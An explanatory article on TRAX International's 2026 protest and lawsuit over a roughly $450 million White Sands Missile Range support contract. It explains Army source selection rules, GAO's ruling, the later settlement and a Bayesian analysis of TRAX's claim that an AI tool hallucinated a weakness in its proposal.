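# The TRAX lawsuit over alleged AI errors in a $450 million Army contract award

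## How the Army chooses a contractor and how a losing bidder can challenge the choice

In late July 2026, TRAX International Corporation, a Las Vegas contractor, sued in the US Court of Federal Claims over a support contract at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The Army had awarded the contract, worth roughly $450 million, to a rival, Southwest Range Services. According to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026), TRAX alleges that an AI tool invented a flaw in its proposal and that nobody on the Army's evaluation board checked it. The Army has conceded that it recorded the flaw by mistake, but the claim that AI made the mistake is TRAX's allegation. The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit.

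In its complaint, TRAX calls the flaw a "classic AI hallucination." The term comes from work on language models, AI systems that generate text by predicting it piece by piece and that people also use to summarize or assess documents. A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads as fact but has no support in its source or in the world. Hallucinations had already appeared in contract disputes, though in the contractors' own filings. Moore and Hudson's *You Can't Spell Sanction without "A" and "I"* lists invented cases, inaccurate quotations and misdescribed authorities among the errors that have brought sanctions. Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement Litigation* describes an example closer to TRAX's complaint, in which a company called Oready, challenging a contract decision, supported its position by citing pages that did not exist in the document.

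### From the solicitation to the findings

Federal agencies buy most goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Part 15 covers negotiated competitions, in which an agency can weigh quality against price and may bargain with the bidders before it decides. Under *Subpart 15.3*, the agency aims to select the proposal that represents the best value, which need not be the cheapest. The Department of Defense's *PGI 215.300* applies the department's own Source Selection Procedures, issued in a memorandum of August 20, 2022, to its part 15 competitions. The Army adds its own supplement.

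Part of this process has since changed. The Department of War's (also called the Defense Department) *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026) has required contracting officers to use a rewritten part 15 since March 16, 2026. The rewrite gives them more discretion over their exchanges with bidders and replaces the term "discussions" with "negotiations," according to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). The Army published the White Sands solicitation in May 2025, under the older text.

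The solicitation is the government's published request for proposals. According to GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), the Army's solicitation at White Sands used one attachment, Section L, to tell bidders what to submit and another, Section M, to explain how the Army would judge proposals and which factors would count most. The Army cannot later change that order of importance without telling bidders. A losing bidder can complain that the evaluators applied a different standard.

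Under the rules, once the proposals are in, the evaluation board (formally the Source Selection Evaluation Board) assesses each one against the solicitation alone and writes up its findings. The selection official (the Source Selection Authority) then compares the proposals and chooses the winner. The contracting officer is the selection official unless the head of the agency appoints someone else. Under the U.S. Army's *Evaluation and Decision Process*, a chapter of the Army's supplement, the board may not compare proposals with one another or recommend a winner unless the selection official asks it to.

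The Army divides the board's work into nine steps. Before the proposals arrive, evaluators train on the solicitation and on how to document the reasons for a rating. The contracting officer then uses a yes-or-no checklist to screen the proposals for missing parts. Separate teams evaluate price, past performance and the other factors, normally at the same time. Each evaluator reads the proposal independently and writes down initial findings. The team then has to meet and reach a consensus on the findings and the rating. Averaging the individual results does not count as consensus. If the evaluators cannot agree without unreasonable delay, they report the majority's conclusion and the dissent. The head of each factor team writes a summary, and the chair of the board combines the summaries into a report on each proposal.

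In principle, a false finding has to get past several people. One evaluator writes it, colleagues who are supposed to know the same proposal agree to it, and two more officials summarize it. But they may not carefully reread the passage behind the finding, and none of the nine steps is a separate check of every finding against the page it cites.

The Source Selection Procedures define the findings by merit and by risk:

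- A *significant strength* is an aspect of a proposal that has appreciable merit, or appreciably exceeds the requirements, to the government's considerable advantage.
- A *strength* is an aspect that has merit or exceeds the requirements in a way that will help the government during the contract.
- A *weakness* is a flaw that increases the risk of unsuccessful performance.
- A *significant weakness* is a flaw that increases that risk appreciably.
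- A *deficiency* is a material failure to meet a requirement, or a combination of significant weaknesses that raises the risk to an unacceptable level.

The department also uses these definitions of weakness and deficiency in other documents, such as *UFC 4-214-02*, one of its facilities manuals. Much of the evaluation is a matter of judgment, so two competent evaluators could disagree over whether a good staffing plan is "appreciably" good. But a weakness has to be a flaw in the proposal, and anyone with a copy can check whether the proposal contains what the evaluator objected to.

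The team uses its findings to assign a color and adjectival rating: blue for outstanding, purple for good, green for acceptable, yellow for marginal, or red for unacceptable. Past performance gets a confidence rating instead, such as Substantial Confidence or Limited Confidence. Evaluators must support every rating with findings and a written explanation. The ratings are coarse, so proposals with the same rating can still differ significantly. At White Sands, both companies were rated blue on the most important factor, but the selection official saw a meaningful difference between them in the underlying findings.

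Evaluators don't give price a color rating. On a fixed-price contract, they may have little more to do than compare the offers. Under the White Sands contract, which is a cost-reimbursement contract, the Army pays the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, so a low bid may just be optimistic. For this type of contract, evaluators must assess whether each bidder's estimate is realistic for the work and arrive at a probable cost.

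Before choosing a winner, the Army can contact bidders for clarifications or discussions. Clarifications are brief exchanges about matters such as clerical errors, and bidders may not revise their proposals afterwards. In discussions, the contracting officer can raise the weaknesses and deficiencies that the board has found, and the bidder can submit a revised proposal. The Army expects its officials to hold discussions for purchases of $100 million or more unless the circumstances make them inappropriate. Discussions are also the best chance to catch a weakness that the board identified wrongly, because the bidder knows its own proposal best and the Army has not yet picked a winner.

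### The best-value tradeoff

The selection official now has the board's reports and the prices. In a best-value tradeoff, the government may pay more for a proposal it judges better, and the official decides whether the better proposal is worth the extra money.

Suppose Bidder A offers to do a job for $100 million and Bidder B for $106 million. The board has given A one strength and one weakness, and B three strengths. The agency said in the solicitation that technical quality would be significantly more important than price. To choose B, the selection official has to look at what B's strengths would do for the government and explain why that is worth the extra $6 million, not just count strengths. For example, B might keep a crew that already knows the site, so work would not stop during the handover. If B's advantages are real but trivial, A should win even though B has more strengths.

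Now suppose the evaluators misread A's proposal and the weakness must be removed. B still has more strengths and still costs $6 million more. Whether the outcome should change depends on what the selection official relied on. If the official chose B for its strengths and gave A's weakness no weight, removing the weakness may change nothing. If the weakness helped justify paying the extra $6 million, a new comparison might favor A. A bidder that challenges an award has to show both the error and that it harmed the bidder's chance of winning, which is legally termed competitive prejudice.

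Real competitions are usually more complicated. U.S. Army guidance includes a sample chart for briefing selection officials, with five imaginary bidders priced from about $116 million to about $172 million. Two of them have identical ratings for technical quality and past performance, but one is rated higher on small business participation and costs about $16 million more. To judge whether the higher rating is worth the extra money, the official needs the findings and the announced weights as well as the chart.

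TRAX itself has won a contract despite a higher price. According to Bloomberg Law's *TRAX Cleared to Perform $780 Million Army Test Center Contract* (2026), the Army chose TRAX's $780 million offer for work at three test centers over Southwest Range's $725 million offer. The Army thought TRAX's advantages in management, the most important factor, justified the higher price. Southwest Range challenged the tradeoff and lost. The two companies have therefore been on both sides of this kind of dispute, and neither can easily argue that the Army must take the cheaper bid.

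The selection official must explain the Army's choice in a decision document that records the comparison and the reasons for it. An inadequate explanation can be grounds for overturning the award. In an earlier case over a government-wide technology contract, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims faulted the agency for failing to determine properly whether a perceived technical advantage was worth a higher price. A selection official who doubts a finding can send it back to the board for another evaluation, though the Army expects that to be rare.

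After the award, the contracting officer has three days to notify the losing bidders in writing. The notice must name the winner, summarize why the bidder lost (unless the prices make that obvious) and mention the right to a debriefing, at which the agency explains its evaluation. Bidders for defense contracts get a somewhat better debriefing than others. Since 2018 they have been able to ask follow-up questions, and according to an article on JD Supra, a legal news site, the department must now also give them a redacted copy of the selection decision in certain procurements. A company that had no discussions with the Army may first learn at the debriefing which weaknesses the board found.

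### Where a losing bidder can protest

A bid protest is a formal challenge to a federal contract competition. A bidder can file one with the agency that made the award, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, an agency of Congress), or the Court of Federal Claims. TRAX went to GAO first.

GAO's lawyers review the record to see whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the solicitation and procurement law. They do not evaluate the proposals again. GAO has 100 days to decide, and GAO (2025) told Congress that it had met this limit for every protest in fiscal year 2025. It received 1,688 cases that year. Of the 380 it decided on the merits, it sustained 53, or 14 percent, most often because of an unreasonable technical evaluation. Protesters get relief more often than this because many agencies correct a problem voluntarily before GAO rules. By GAO's broader measure, which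 counts those corrections, protesters got some form of relief in 52 percent of cases.

A timely protest at GAO also automatically pauses work on the new contract. After a debriefing, a bidder has five days to file if it wants the pause. ATP Gov, which had lost an Air Force order for satellite terminals, filed later than that, so the winner kept working. GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024 because the Air Force had told bidders that their terminals needed a certain certification by the time they submitted proposals, then picked a winner whose terminal did not have it. But GAO can only recommend a remedy, and the Air Force refused to reopen the competition, citing the cost of ending a contract already under way, delay and national security. GAO reported to Congress that the decision left ATP without effective relief. Such refusals are uncommon, and this was the only one GAO reported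 for fiscal 2025.

A judge at the Court of Federal Claims reviews the administrative record, meaning the documents behind the agency's decision, and can issue a binding order rather than just a recommendation. In July 2025 Judge Zachary Somers barred the Army from canceling a $365 million engineering procurement because it had not given adequate reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army 'Flunked' Assignment to Justify Procurement Cancellation* (2025). The Army could still cancel if it found a lawful way to do so. In a case closer to TRAX's, a judge threw out an Army Corps of Engineers award for a river project in Oklahoma after ruling that a disparity in the evaluation of the proposals may have decided which company won, according to Law360's *Feds Ordered To Revisit Lock-And-Dam Contract Award*.

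Filing a protest at the court does not automatically pause the work. A protester that wants the work to stop has to ask the judge for a preliminary injunction, which the judge may deny. In a Marine Corps case that the law firm Pillsbury has summarized, the judge denied an injunction to a company called Marathon, which later lost on the merits too.

A bidder that loses at GAO can still take the same complaint to the court. The judge makes a fresh review of what the agency did. GAO's ruling does not bind the court, although a judge may find its reasoning persuasive. GAO denied TRAX's protest on May 14, 2026, and about ten weeks later TRAX asked the court to make the Army evaluate the bids again.

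## The White Sands competition and the GAO ruling

TRAX did the support work at White Sands for 13 years before Southwest Range took over. White Sands is the Defense Department's largest open-air land test site, where the military tests missiles, conventional munitions, unmanned systems and directed-energy weapons. The support contractor supplies people and equipment to the White Sands Test Center, a tenant on the range. HigherGov's *W51EW726CA001*, a page of contract data, lists duties that include fabrication, running the ammunition supply point and supporting a high-energy laser test facility. It gives an estimated average workforce of 426 full-time workers.

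According to Judge Kaplan (2019) of the Court of Federal Claims, the Army held a competition in 2018 for the contract that would follow TRAX's expiring one. TRAX proposed to cut costs by using a mostly part-time workforce with no paid holidays or vacation. The evaluation board doubted that skilled people would stay on those terms and saw "a real possibility of a union strike." The Army dropped TRAX from the competition, GAO denied its protests, and Kaplan dismissed its lawsuit because TRAX had not established standing.

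Southwest Range won a five-year contract worth up to $377 million, as Nelson reported in *Southwest Range Services to Support Army Test Operations Under Potential $377M Contract* (2019). The Army expected that contract to end in August 2024, but the next competition ran late. In January 2025 the Army announced in the notice *W91151-19-C-0008 MSS Extension* (2025) that it intended to extend the contract by up to 18 months. Southwest Range therefore entered the new competition as the incumbent, with the workforce already on its payroll.

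### What the Army asked for

The Army published the solicitation on May 23, 2025, and amended it three times. *Mission Support Services* (2025), SAM Daily's copy of the Army's notice, lists July 16 as the deadline for proposals. The attachments included historical workload data, vehicle usage figures and a collective bargaining agreement, which gave other companies some of the information Southwest Range already had.

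The Army planned to award a single cost-plus-fixed-fee contract with a three-month phase-in and a nine-month base period. It could then extend the contract through four one-year options and a final six-month option, for a total of up to five and a half years.

GAO set out the four factors in the solicitation and how they ranked:

1. Mission capability, which was significantly more important than past performance.
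2. Past performance, which was more important than small business participation.
3. Small business participation.
4. Cost/price, which counted for significantly less than the other three factors combined.

Mission capability had two subfactors, and the first, management and staffing, was significantly more important than the second, continuity of operations. For management and staffing, bidders had to submit résumés for key personnel, an organization chart showing who controlled what, and a plan for recruiting and keeping workers. They also had to explain how they would find specialists at short notice, because the amount of testing can change unpredictably.

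For continuity of operations, bidders had to describe how they would take over the work without disrupting it, which qualified people they had ready to start, and how they would look after government property. They also had to explain their approach to the "realignment of incumbent personnel," roughly meaning how they would fit the people already doing the work into their own organization. The Army said it would judge whether that approach would minimize interruptions and delays. It later admitted that it had mistakenly assigned TRAX a weakness for its answer on this point.

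### Ratings, findings and prices

Three companies submitted proposals on time. GAO published the results for two of them:

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Mission capability** | Blue/Outstanding | Blue/Outstanding |
| Management and staffing | Blue/Outstanding: 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | Blue/Outstanding: 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | Purple/Good: 2 strengths, 1 weakness | Blue/Outstanding: 3 significant strengths |
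| **Past performance** | Substantial Confidence | Substantial Confidence |
| **Small business participation** | Blue/Outstanding | Blue/Outstanding |
| **Total evaluated cost/price** | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The two companies received almost the same color ratings, with TRAX rated lower only on the less important of the two mission capability subfactors. The findings behind those ratings differed much more. Each company had four strengths across the two subfactors, but Southwest Range had five significant strengths and TRAX had one.

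The selection official listed these totals, then wrote that the details of Southwest Range's strengths were "notable" and gave examples. He saw no meaningful distinction between the companies in past performance or small business participation, so only mission capability could justify paying more. Southwest Range's price was about $29.4 million, or 7.0%, higher than TRAX's. The official decided that its technical superiority was worth the difference, noting that the solicitation gave mission capability heavy weight and price little.

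The Defense Department announced the award in February 2026. The announcement, which HigherGov reproduces, lists an amount of $445,943,100, slightly below the evaluated price, and an estimated completion date of July 17, 2031.

### The mistaken weakness

In its first filing at GAO, TRAX challenged the weakness the evaluation board had assigned it for proposing to mirror the range's organizational structure when realigning incumbent personnel. TRAX said its proposal referred to "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that nothing in the relevant part suggested such an approach. The Army told GAO that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but argued that the error was harmless.

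By TRAX's account, the word did appear in the proposal, but the board mistook it for the answer to a question that TRAX had answered elsewhere in different terms. Anyone who checked the section on realignment could have caught the mistake. GAO did not explain why the board considered mirroring a risk or how the board made the mistake. The published decision does not mention AI; that allegation comes from TRAX's July complaint.

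GAO did not need to know what caused the error, because it agreed with the Army that the error had not competitively prejudiced TRAX. It gave two reasons. First, the selection official mentioned the weakness when he listed each company's findings, but not when he explained why Southwest Range's proposal was better. That explanation dealt only with Southwest Range's strengths and significant strengths. Second, the weakness fell under continuity of operations, the less important subfactor. GAO concluded that the official had not relied on the weakness, and cited two of its earlier decisions, from 2016 and 2020, in which it had found no prejudice for the same reason.

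The official's explanation matters more than the ranking of the subfactors, since a weakness in a less important subfactor could still change a close decision. The totals also support GAO's conclusion, because even without the weakness, Southwest Range has five significant strengths to TRAX's one.

GAO did not say whether the board would have raised TRAX's rating for continuity of operations from purple to blue without the weakness. With a blue rating, TRAX would have matched Southwest Range on every factor and subfactor, and its proposal was $29.4 million cheaper. The selection official could still have preferred Southwest Range based on the underlying findings, as he did for management and staffing, where both companies already had blue ratings.

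### The strengths that TRAX attacked

The award was based on Southwest Range's strengths, so TRAX stood to gain more by showing that the board should not have assigned them. TRAX made several such arguments in later filings. GAO discussed three in detail, all concerning significant strengths, and rejected every one.

The first was for staff retention. The board had credited Southwest Range with proposing to keep 100% of the incumbent workforce, which would preserve critical skills and knowledge of the site. TRAX found a passage in the proposal that referred to a 97% retention rate and argued that Southwest Range had offered only that. But Southwest Range had also written that its "pre-award priority is to retain the entire incumbent workforce." GAO read the 97% as a description of the past: how many workers the company had kept when it took over the previous contract. A chart in the same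 section of the proposal supported this reading, since it showed 3% attrition on the first day of that contract, in December 2019. Southwest Range was using the old figure to show that the new plan was feasible. (The workers it kept in 2019 had presumably been TRAX's, because TRAX held the contract until that November.)

TRAX argued that Southwest Range had not proposed to keep all of the staff, but the proposal shows that it had. A skeptical evaluator could still have given less credit for the same text, because it made keeping the staff a priority without guaranteeing it, and a company that once kept 97% of the staff might not keep everyone the next time.

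TRAX also objected to the significant strength assigned to Southwest Range's management structure. The board thought its "minimal and streamlined layers of management" could speed up decisions and reduce delays. TRAX argued that its own structure was leaner, mainly citing the fewer labor hours it had proposed for its program management office. GAO pointed out that the board was considering how decisions moved through the organization, not the size of the office. GAO compared the two organization charts and found that every department responsible for the substantive work in Southwest Range's chart reported directly to the program manager, while several in TRAX's reported to a deputy program manager first.

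GAO treated this as a complaint of unequal treatment, which requires a protester to show that its proposal was nearly identical to the winner's on the point in question but did not get the same credit. The charts were enough to defeat TRAX's claim. A significant strength must, by definition, be a considerable advantage to the government. The charts don't show whether one fewer layer of management meets that standard, but GAO leaves such judgments to the agency.

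GAO rejected the third argument. Under continuity of operations, the board gave Southwest Range a significant strength and mentioned its use of the Project Cost Management System, a government-owned system that every bidder had to use. TRAX argued that using it had nothing to do with realigning incumbent personnel, so the Army must have applied a criterion that was not in the solicitation. GAO found that the cost system was only one item in a longer passage of the proposal. Southwest Range had described how it stored knowledge in shared systems, including libraries of standard operating procedures and a training system whose name GAO redacted, so that the work would not depend on individual memory. As a result, it said, staff would have no new systems or processes to learn. The board credited this whole approach, and the Army had said in the solicitation that it would look at how well bidders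 avoided interruptions.

Part of that advantage came from already holding the contract. Staff who have used a company's procedures for years won't need to relearn them, and a new contractor can't easily match that. But the Army had asked how each bidder would avoid disruption, and Southwest Range had a good answer.

Southwest Range received this significant strength for "a superior approach to realignment of incumbent personnel," the same item on which the board had wrongly assigned TRAX a weakness. GAO did not say how the board would have rated the approach TRAX actually proposed, which might have earned a strength or nothing at all. A strength would have narrowed Southwest Range's lead, but the difference in significant strengths would have remained.

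### The other grounds

TRAX also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that Southwest Range would have to test products made by affiliates of EWA Warrior Services, one of its three owners. The Army took sworn statements from company officers and had test officials at White Sands check a list of the affiliates' deliveries to the military. The Army found no sign of such testing, and GAO saw no clear evidence that the investigation was unreasonable. TRAX's past performance ratings for similar work at Yuma Proving Ground were almost all "exceptional", compared with about half of Southwest Range's ratings at White Sands. GAO accepted the Army's view that the difference was not meaningful, partly because an Army official had given Southwest Range top marks in every area in June 2025.

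TRAX dropped two other claims before the ruling. According to GAO, these alleged errors in the price evaluation and bias against TRAX by the evaluation board's chair. GAO had already dismissed a third claim, about Southwest Range's accounting system. When GAO released its decision on May 20, Bloomberg Tax's *Southwest Range Keeps $449 Million Army Missile Testing Award* (2026) opened with the conflict-of-interest claim.

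### The January 2026 case, in which TRAX was the winner

Four months before its White Sands ruling, GAO decided a dispute between the same two companies, represented by the same two law firms, with the roles reversed. The dispute concerned the contract for three Army test centers, in Arizona, Alaska and Panama, which TRAX had won despite its higher price. GAO's *Southwest Range Services, LLC* (2026), dated January 9, puts the premium at about $55.5 million, or 7.7% of the lower price.

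As at White Sands, the non-price factors combined were significantly more important than price, and management outweighed the rest. Both companies received outstanding ratings for management overall, but TRAX's transition plan was rated outstanding and Southwest Range's only acceptable. The selection official cited TRAX's university partnerships and fast transition plan as reasons to pay more.

Southwest Range complained that it had also offered university partnerships but received no credit for them. GAO compared the proposals and found TRAX's much more specific. TRAX named its partner colleges near Yuma and described a sponsorship that had led it to hire 25 engineers, while Southwest Range gave less detail about what it would do and what its partnerships had achieved. Southwest Range also argued that the board had failed to document that it had considered five potential strengths in the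 company's proposal. GAO answered that an agency does not have to explain why a particular feature received no strength.

The protest also challenged the selection official's use of an average yearly price difference over seven years, which left out a possible six-month extension. GAO saw no harm in this because he had also compared the full totals, and including the extension would have changed the yearly average by only $10,072.

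The Army made a clear mistake in TRAX's favor in that competition. To judge past performance, its evaluators reviewed an official report on TRAX's old contract at White Sands. The report described more than 320 cases of lost government property, worth about $250,000, and called TRAX's property management practices inadequate. The evaluators copied this passage into their evaluation but did not discuss it. The evaluation board then wrote that the evaluators had identified nothing negative, and neither the advisory council that reviewed the board's work nor the selection official noticed the problem. During the protest, the contracting officer told GAO that the report did not mention property issues related to the transition. The evaluators had also recorded two of the report's ratings of TRAX as "exceptional" when they were "very good."

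GAO agreed that the Army had failed to consider the lost property but denied the protest. The officials who wrote the report had rated TRAX's management "very good" despite the losses. The Army's confidence in TRAX rested mainly on its excellent record under the existing test center contract, which was more relevant to the new work. Southwest Range therefore could not show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake.

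Neither company appears to have blamed AI for that error, which several groups of officials missed even though they had the passage in front of them. In both cases GAO found an error and then asked whether it had affected the award. At White Sands, the Army put a false finding on the losing bidder's record, under the most important factor, whereas in January it overlooked a true criticism of the winner. The test center competition also included discussions with bidders, after which the Army evaluated final proposals. GAO mentions no discussions at White Sands, where they might have let TRAX point out that it had not proposed mirroring.

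When GAO declined to re-evaluate the White Sands proposals in May, it cited the January ruling that had protected TRAX's own award.

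## What TRAX alleges about AI and what the Army has said

In late July 2026, TRAX challenged the White Sands award in the Court of Federal Claims and alleged that an AI tool had made up the mistaken weakness. That explanation does not appear in GAO's decision. The two sides have since settled. By November 24, 2026, Washington Technology, a trade publication on government contracting, had reported that the Army paid TRAX's legal fees and apologized for not fully disclosing its use of AI in evaluating the proposals.

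In August it was still unclear whether AI had played any part in the White Sands evaluation. The Army's apology for failing to disclose the use of AI strongly suggests that AI was used, but the Army did not admit in it that AI wrote the weakness. It could have made the same apology if a tool had only checked the proposals for missing pages. Because the parties settled, the judge does not have to decide what the tool did.

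### The claims in the complaint

TRAX first addressed the weakness that the evaluation board had assigned it for supposedly proposing to mirror the range's organizational structure. According to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*, TRAX wrote that the weakness "appears to be" an AI hallucination with "made-up references to TRAX's proposal." In the passages that reporters quoted, TRAX cites no log, prompt or witness to show that a tool wrote the weakness. It infers this from what the error looks like and from the Army's failure to explain how it happened.

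Some news coverage was less cautious. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* and an article in Defense One both said the complaint alleged that the Army's AI hallucinated multiple times. Both articles give only one example, the weakness that the Army had already conceded was a mistake.

The phrase "made-up references" also seems inconsistent with what TRAX had told GAO, which was that the board had put a real reference to mirroring in the wrong context. Both descriptions could be true if, for example, the board cited a passage on realigning staff that TRAX never wrote, using a word that TRAX had used elsewhere. An invented reference would be stronger evidence of AI use than a misplaced one, because people often put a real sentence in the wrong context but seldom invent one.

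TRAX next alleged that nobody on the evaluation board checked the weakness before the board sent its report to the selection official. This inference is better supported than the one about AI, because a careful comparison with the section on realignment should have exposed the error. But an evaluator could have checked it poorly, for example by searching the proposal for "mirroring" and stopping once they found the word. The allegation also doesn't depend on whether AI was used, because the board was responsible for its findings regardless of who or what drafted them.

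TRAX said that the selection official "simply adopted" the strengths, weaknesses and other findings in the board's report. If he took those findings as given, an error by an AI tool could have affected his decision even if he never used the tool. Adopting the board's findings is not irregular in itself, and the official, at White Sands, compared the two proposals himself.

The complaint's last claim about AI concerned Southwest Range's strengths. TRAX complained that the Army's records did not show whether a board member or an AI tool had identified the strengths TRAX was challenging. TRAX did not need to say that a tool had identified them to make this claim.

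This claim could have mattered more to the outcome than the one about the weakness. By GAO's reading, the selection official had relied on those strengths and not on the weakness, so doubts about where the strengths came from would call his reasoning into question.

Showing that a tool had found the strengths would not be enough, however, because a strength can be accurate even if software identified it first. GAO had found support in the proposals for the three strengths it discussed. TRAX answered that the court's deference to agency discretion covers the judgments of officials but not algorithms.

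That argument is strongest where a finding calls for judgment. A tool might correctly report that Southwest Range planned to keep the entire incumbent workforce, but the Army's procedures leave evaluators to decide whether this was a considerable advantage to the government, and so a *significant* strength. TRAX had a point if an evaluator just pasted in the tool's draft, but the judgment was arguably still the evaluator's if they read the draft, looked at the proposal and agreed.

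TRAX asked the court to order the Army to evaluate the proposals again and make a new award decision. It argued that a different result was reasonably possible without the weakness because Southwest Range's price was $29.4 million higher. The Army could have fully complied with such an order and still chosen Southwest Range.

### The Army's answers

The Army conceded the mistake at GAO but, according to TRAX, never explained how it came about.

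The Army said the selection official had not used AI to evaluate proposals. TRAX alleged in its complaint that the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board had relied on it. When reporters asked in August, the Army declined to comment on the litigation.

The Army's statement about the selection official could be accurate without addressing TRAX's main allegation, that the error began with the board. To rule out AI as the cause, the Army would also have had to account for the board's work.

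The Army could have had innocent reasons for not denying that the board used AI. Lawyers in a dispute tend to avoid volunteering information, and the Army's lawyers may not have known what every evaluator had done, since an evaluator can paste a few pages into a chatbot without telling the contracting officer. But if the board had used no AI and the Army knew it, a plain denial would have been easy and would have removed much of TRAX's case. The later apology suggests that the Army could not make that denial.

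If the Army's statement about the selection official is true, someone else used AI in the evaluation. That person may have been on the team that assessed mission capability, where the mistaken weakness arose. They may equally have worked on price or past performance, in which case the tool had nothing to do with mirroring.

The payment of legal fees is weak evidence about what caused the error. An agency might pay because its own records showed that an AI tool had written the weakness, but it might also pay to avoid an expensive and distracting lawsuit over a $450 million contract, or to avoid handing over records of how its evaluators use AI. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at the firm Tully Rinckey, had told Federal News Network that the case was an opportunity to find out how much information about AI a contractor could force the government to produce. A settlement leaves that question for a later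 case.

By late November 2026, the main points stood as follows:

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| The weakness was a mistake | The Army conceded this at GAO |
| The Army did not fully disclose its use of AI in the evaluation | The Army apologized for this when it settled |
| The selection official did not use AI | The Army stated this |
| AI invented the weakness | TRAX alleged this; the concession and the apology do not establish it |
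| Nobody on the board checked the weakness | TRAX alleged this, and the error makes it plausible |
| AI identified some of Southwest Range's strengths | TRAX raised this as a possibility |
| Which findings, if any, a tool drafted | Unknown |

TRAX got further than Salient CRGT, a contractor that had earlier alleged that a Defense Department agency used AI in place of human employees to evaluate bids. GAO considered that allegation abandoned and dismissed it in January 2026, according to Washington Technology. David Timm, a partner at Burr & Forman, expects more such protests but thinks they will be hard to prove if agencies do not disclose their use of AI.

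### Other explanations for the mistake

A language model could have made this error. If asked to assess the proposal's plan for realigning incumbent personnel, it might mistake the sentence about mirroring for the plan and write a fluent criticism of something TRAX never proposed.

A hurried evaluator could have made the same mistake. The proposals were long, and the bidders had to discuss staff in several places. According to GAO's citations, Southwest Range mentioned its 97% retention rate on page 40 of its mission capability proposal, charted attrition on page 44, stated its aim of keeping the entire workforce on page 50, and described its knowledge systems on pages 71 and 72. An evaluator who read TRAX's equivalent pages one afternoon and wrote up the findings the next day could easily have remembered the mirroring but forgotten what it referred to.

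TRAX's side made a comparable error in the same dispute when it mistook Southwest Range's old 97% retention figure for the company's new offer. The parallel isn't exact, because an advocate has reasons to read a rival's proposal uncharitably, but both errors took a real phrase from one context and used it to answer a question from another. No one has suggested that AI was responsible for the error by TRAX's side.

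The evaluator could also have copied the weakness from another document. The Army received three proposals, and the evaluators had to write findings on each under the same headings. If another bidder had proposed mirroring, an evaluator could have pasted the criticism into the wrong file. Southwest Range received no weakness under continuity of operations, so the more likely source would be the write-up of the third bidder, whose results GAO did not publish, or a document from an earlier competition. But TRAX's proposal did contain the word "mirroring," so a pasted weakness would have had to match it by coincidence. That's possible, particularly if contractors commonly offer to mirror a customer's organization, but a simple misreading seems more plausible.

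Bias is another conceivable cause. TRAX accused the board's chair of bias against it but withdrew the claim before GAO ruled. An evaluator who disliked TRAX might have been more likely to see a flaw and accept it without checking. Since TRAX withdrew the claim, there is little reason to favor this explanation over carelessness.

These explanations can also overlap. An evaluator might have asked an AI tool to find everything in TRAX's proposal about organizing staff, and the tool might have correctly returned the sentence on mirroring, which the evaluator then mistook for the realignment plan. AI would have contributed to that error without hallucinating. Or a person might have written the weakness in rough notes and used a tool to turn them into formal prose, so the text could look machine-written even though the mistake was human.

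### How far the error points to AI

The mistaken weakness is some evidence of AI if a tool is more likely than a person to make that kind of mistake. How much it should persuade anyone depends on how likely it was, before considering the mistake, that a tool had drafted the finding. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

**Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

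The likelihood ratio here is the chance of such an error in an AI-drafted finding divided by the chance of it in a human-drafted one. All the figures below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of the Army's tools or evaluators.

Suppose a tool drafted 500 findings and people drafted another 500, and that 3% of the tool's findings and 1% of the people's contain a misplaced reference like the one about mirroring. The tool would have made 15 such errors and the people 5, so an error picked at random would have a 75% chance of being the tool's. Seeing such an error in a finding would therefore raise the odds that the tool drafted it from 1:1 to 3:1.

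Now suppose that the tool drafted only 100 of the findings and people drafted the other 900. At the same error rates, the tool makes 3 errors and people make 9. The chance that a given error came from the tool is 3 in 12, or 25%, so a person probably made it, even though the tool is as error-prone as before and the mistake looks the same.

The likelihood ratio is uncertain as well. If the board took a real sentence from the wrong section, as TRAX's account to GAO implies, the ratio might be close to 1, because people do this often. If the board quoted words that appear nowhere in the proposal, the ratio might be 10 or more. The table shows the probability that a tool drafted the finding for a few combinations:

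| Share of findings drafted by AI | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 25% | 25% | 50% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 91% |

The Army has conceded only one error. More errors of the same type would strengthen TRAX's case, especially if several were references to things not in the proposal.

Before the settlement, outsiders could only guess whether the board used AI and, if so, how many of the findings a tool had drafted. Other Army projects made some use plausible. According to the U.S. Army's *Army AI prototypes speed up acquisition, enable faster capability delivery*, an Army program office used an AI prototype in fiscal 2025 while awarding two supply contracts, and the Army was extending the pilots to service purchases. ExecutiveGov reported that the same office expected to make awards in fiscal 2026 for two AI tools designed for source selection,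 the stage at which evaluators judge bids.

None of this shows what happened at White Sands. The prototypes were meant to speed up the paperwork that precedes an award, including drafting solicitations, which is different from finding flaws in a proposal. The source selection tools may also have come too late, since proposals for White Sands were due in July 2025 and fiscal 2026 did not begin until October. If the evaluators used AI, it may well have been another product.

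In August, someone might have put the chance that the board used AI at 40% and guessed that, if it did, AI drafted a quarter of the findings. That gives a 10% chance that AI drafted this one. The error, with a likelihood ratio of 3, raises that chance to 25%. The apology makes it much more likely that AI had some role. If that role was drafting the board's findings, and the guess of a quarter still holds, the starting chance becomes 25% and the error raises it to 50%.

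But the apology may also justify raising or lowering the guess of a quarter. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that using AI to check whether proposals comply with instructions is different from using it to evaluate them. If the Army's tool only checked compliance, it probably drafted none of the findings, and the chance that it invented the weakness is close to zero, even if the mistake resembles a hallucination. If evaluators used it to draft every finding, it almost certainly drafted this one too.

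## How the Defense Department uses AI to evaluate bids

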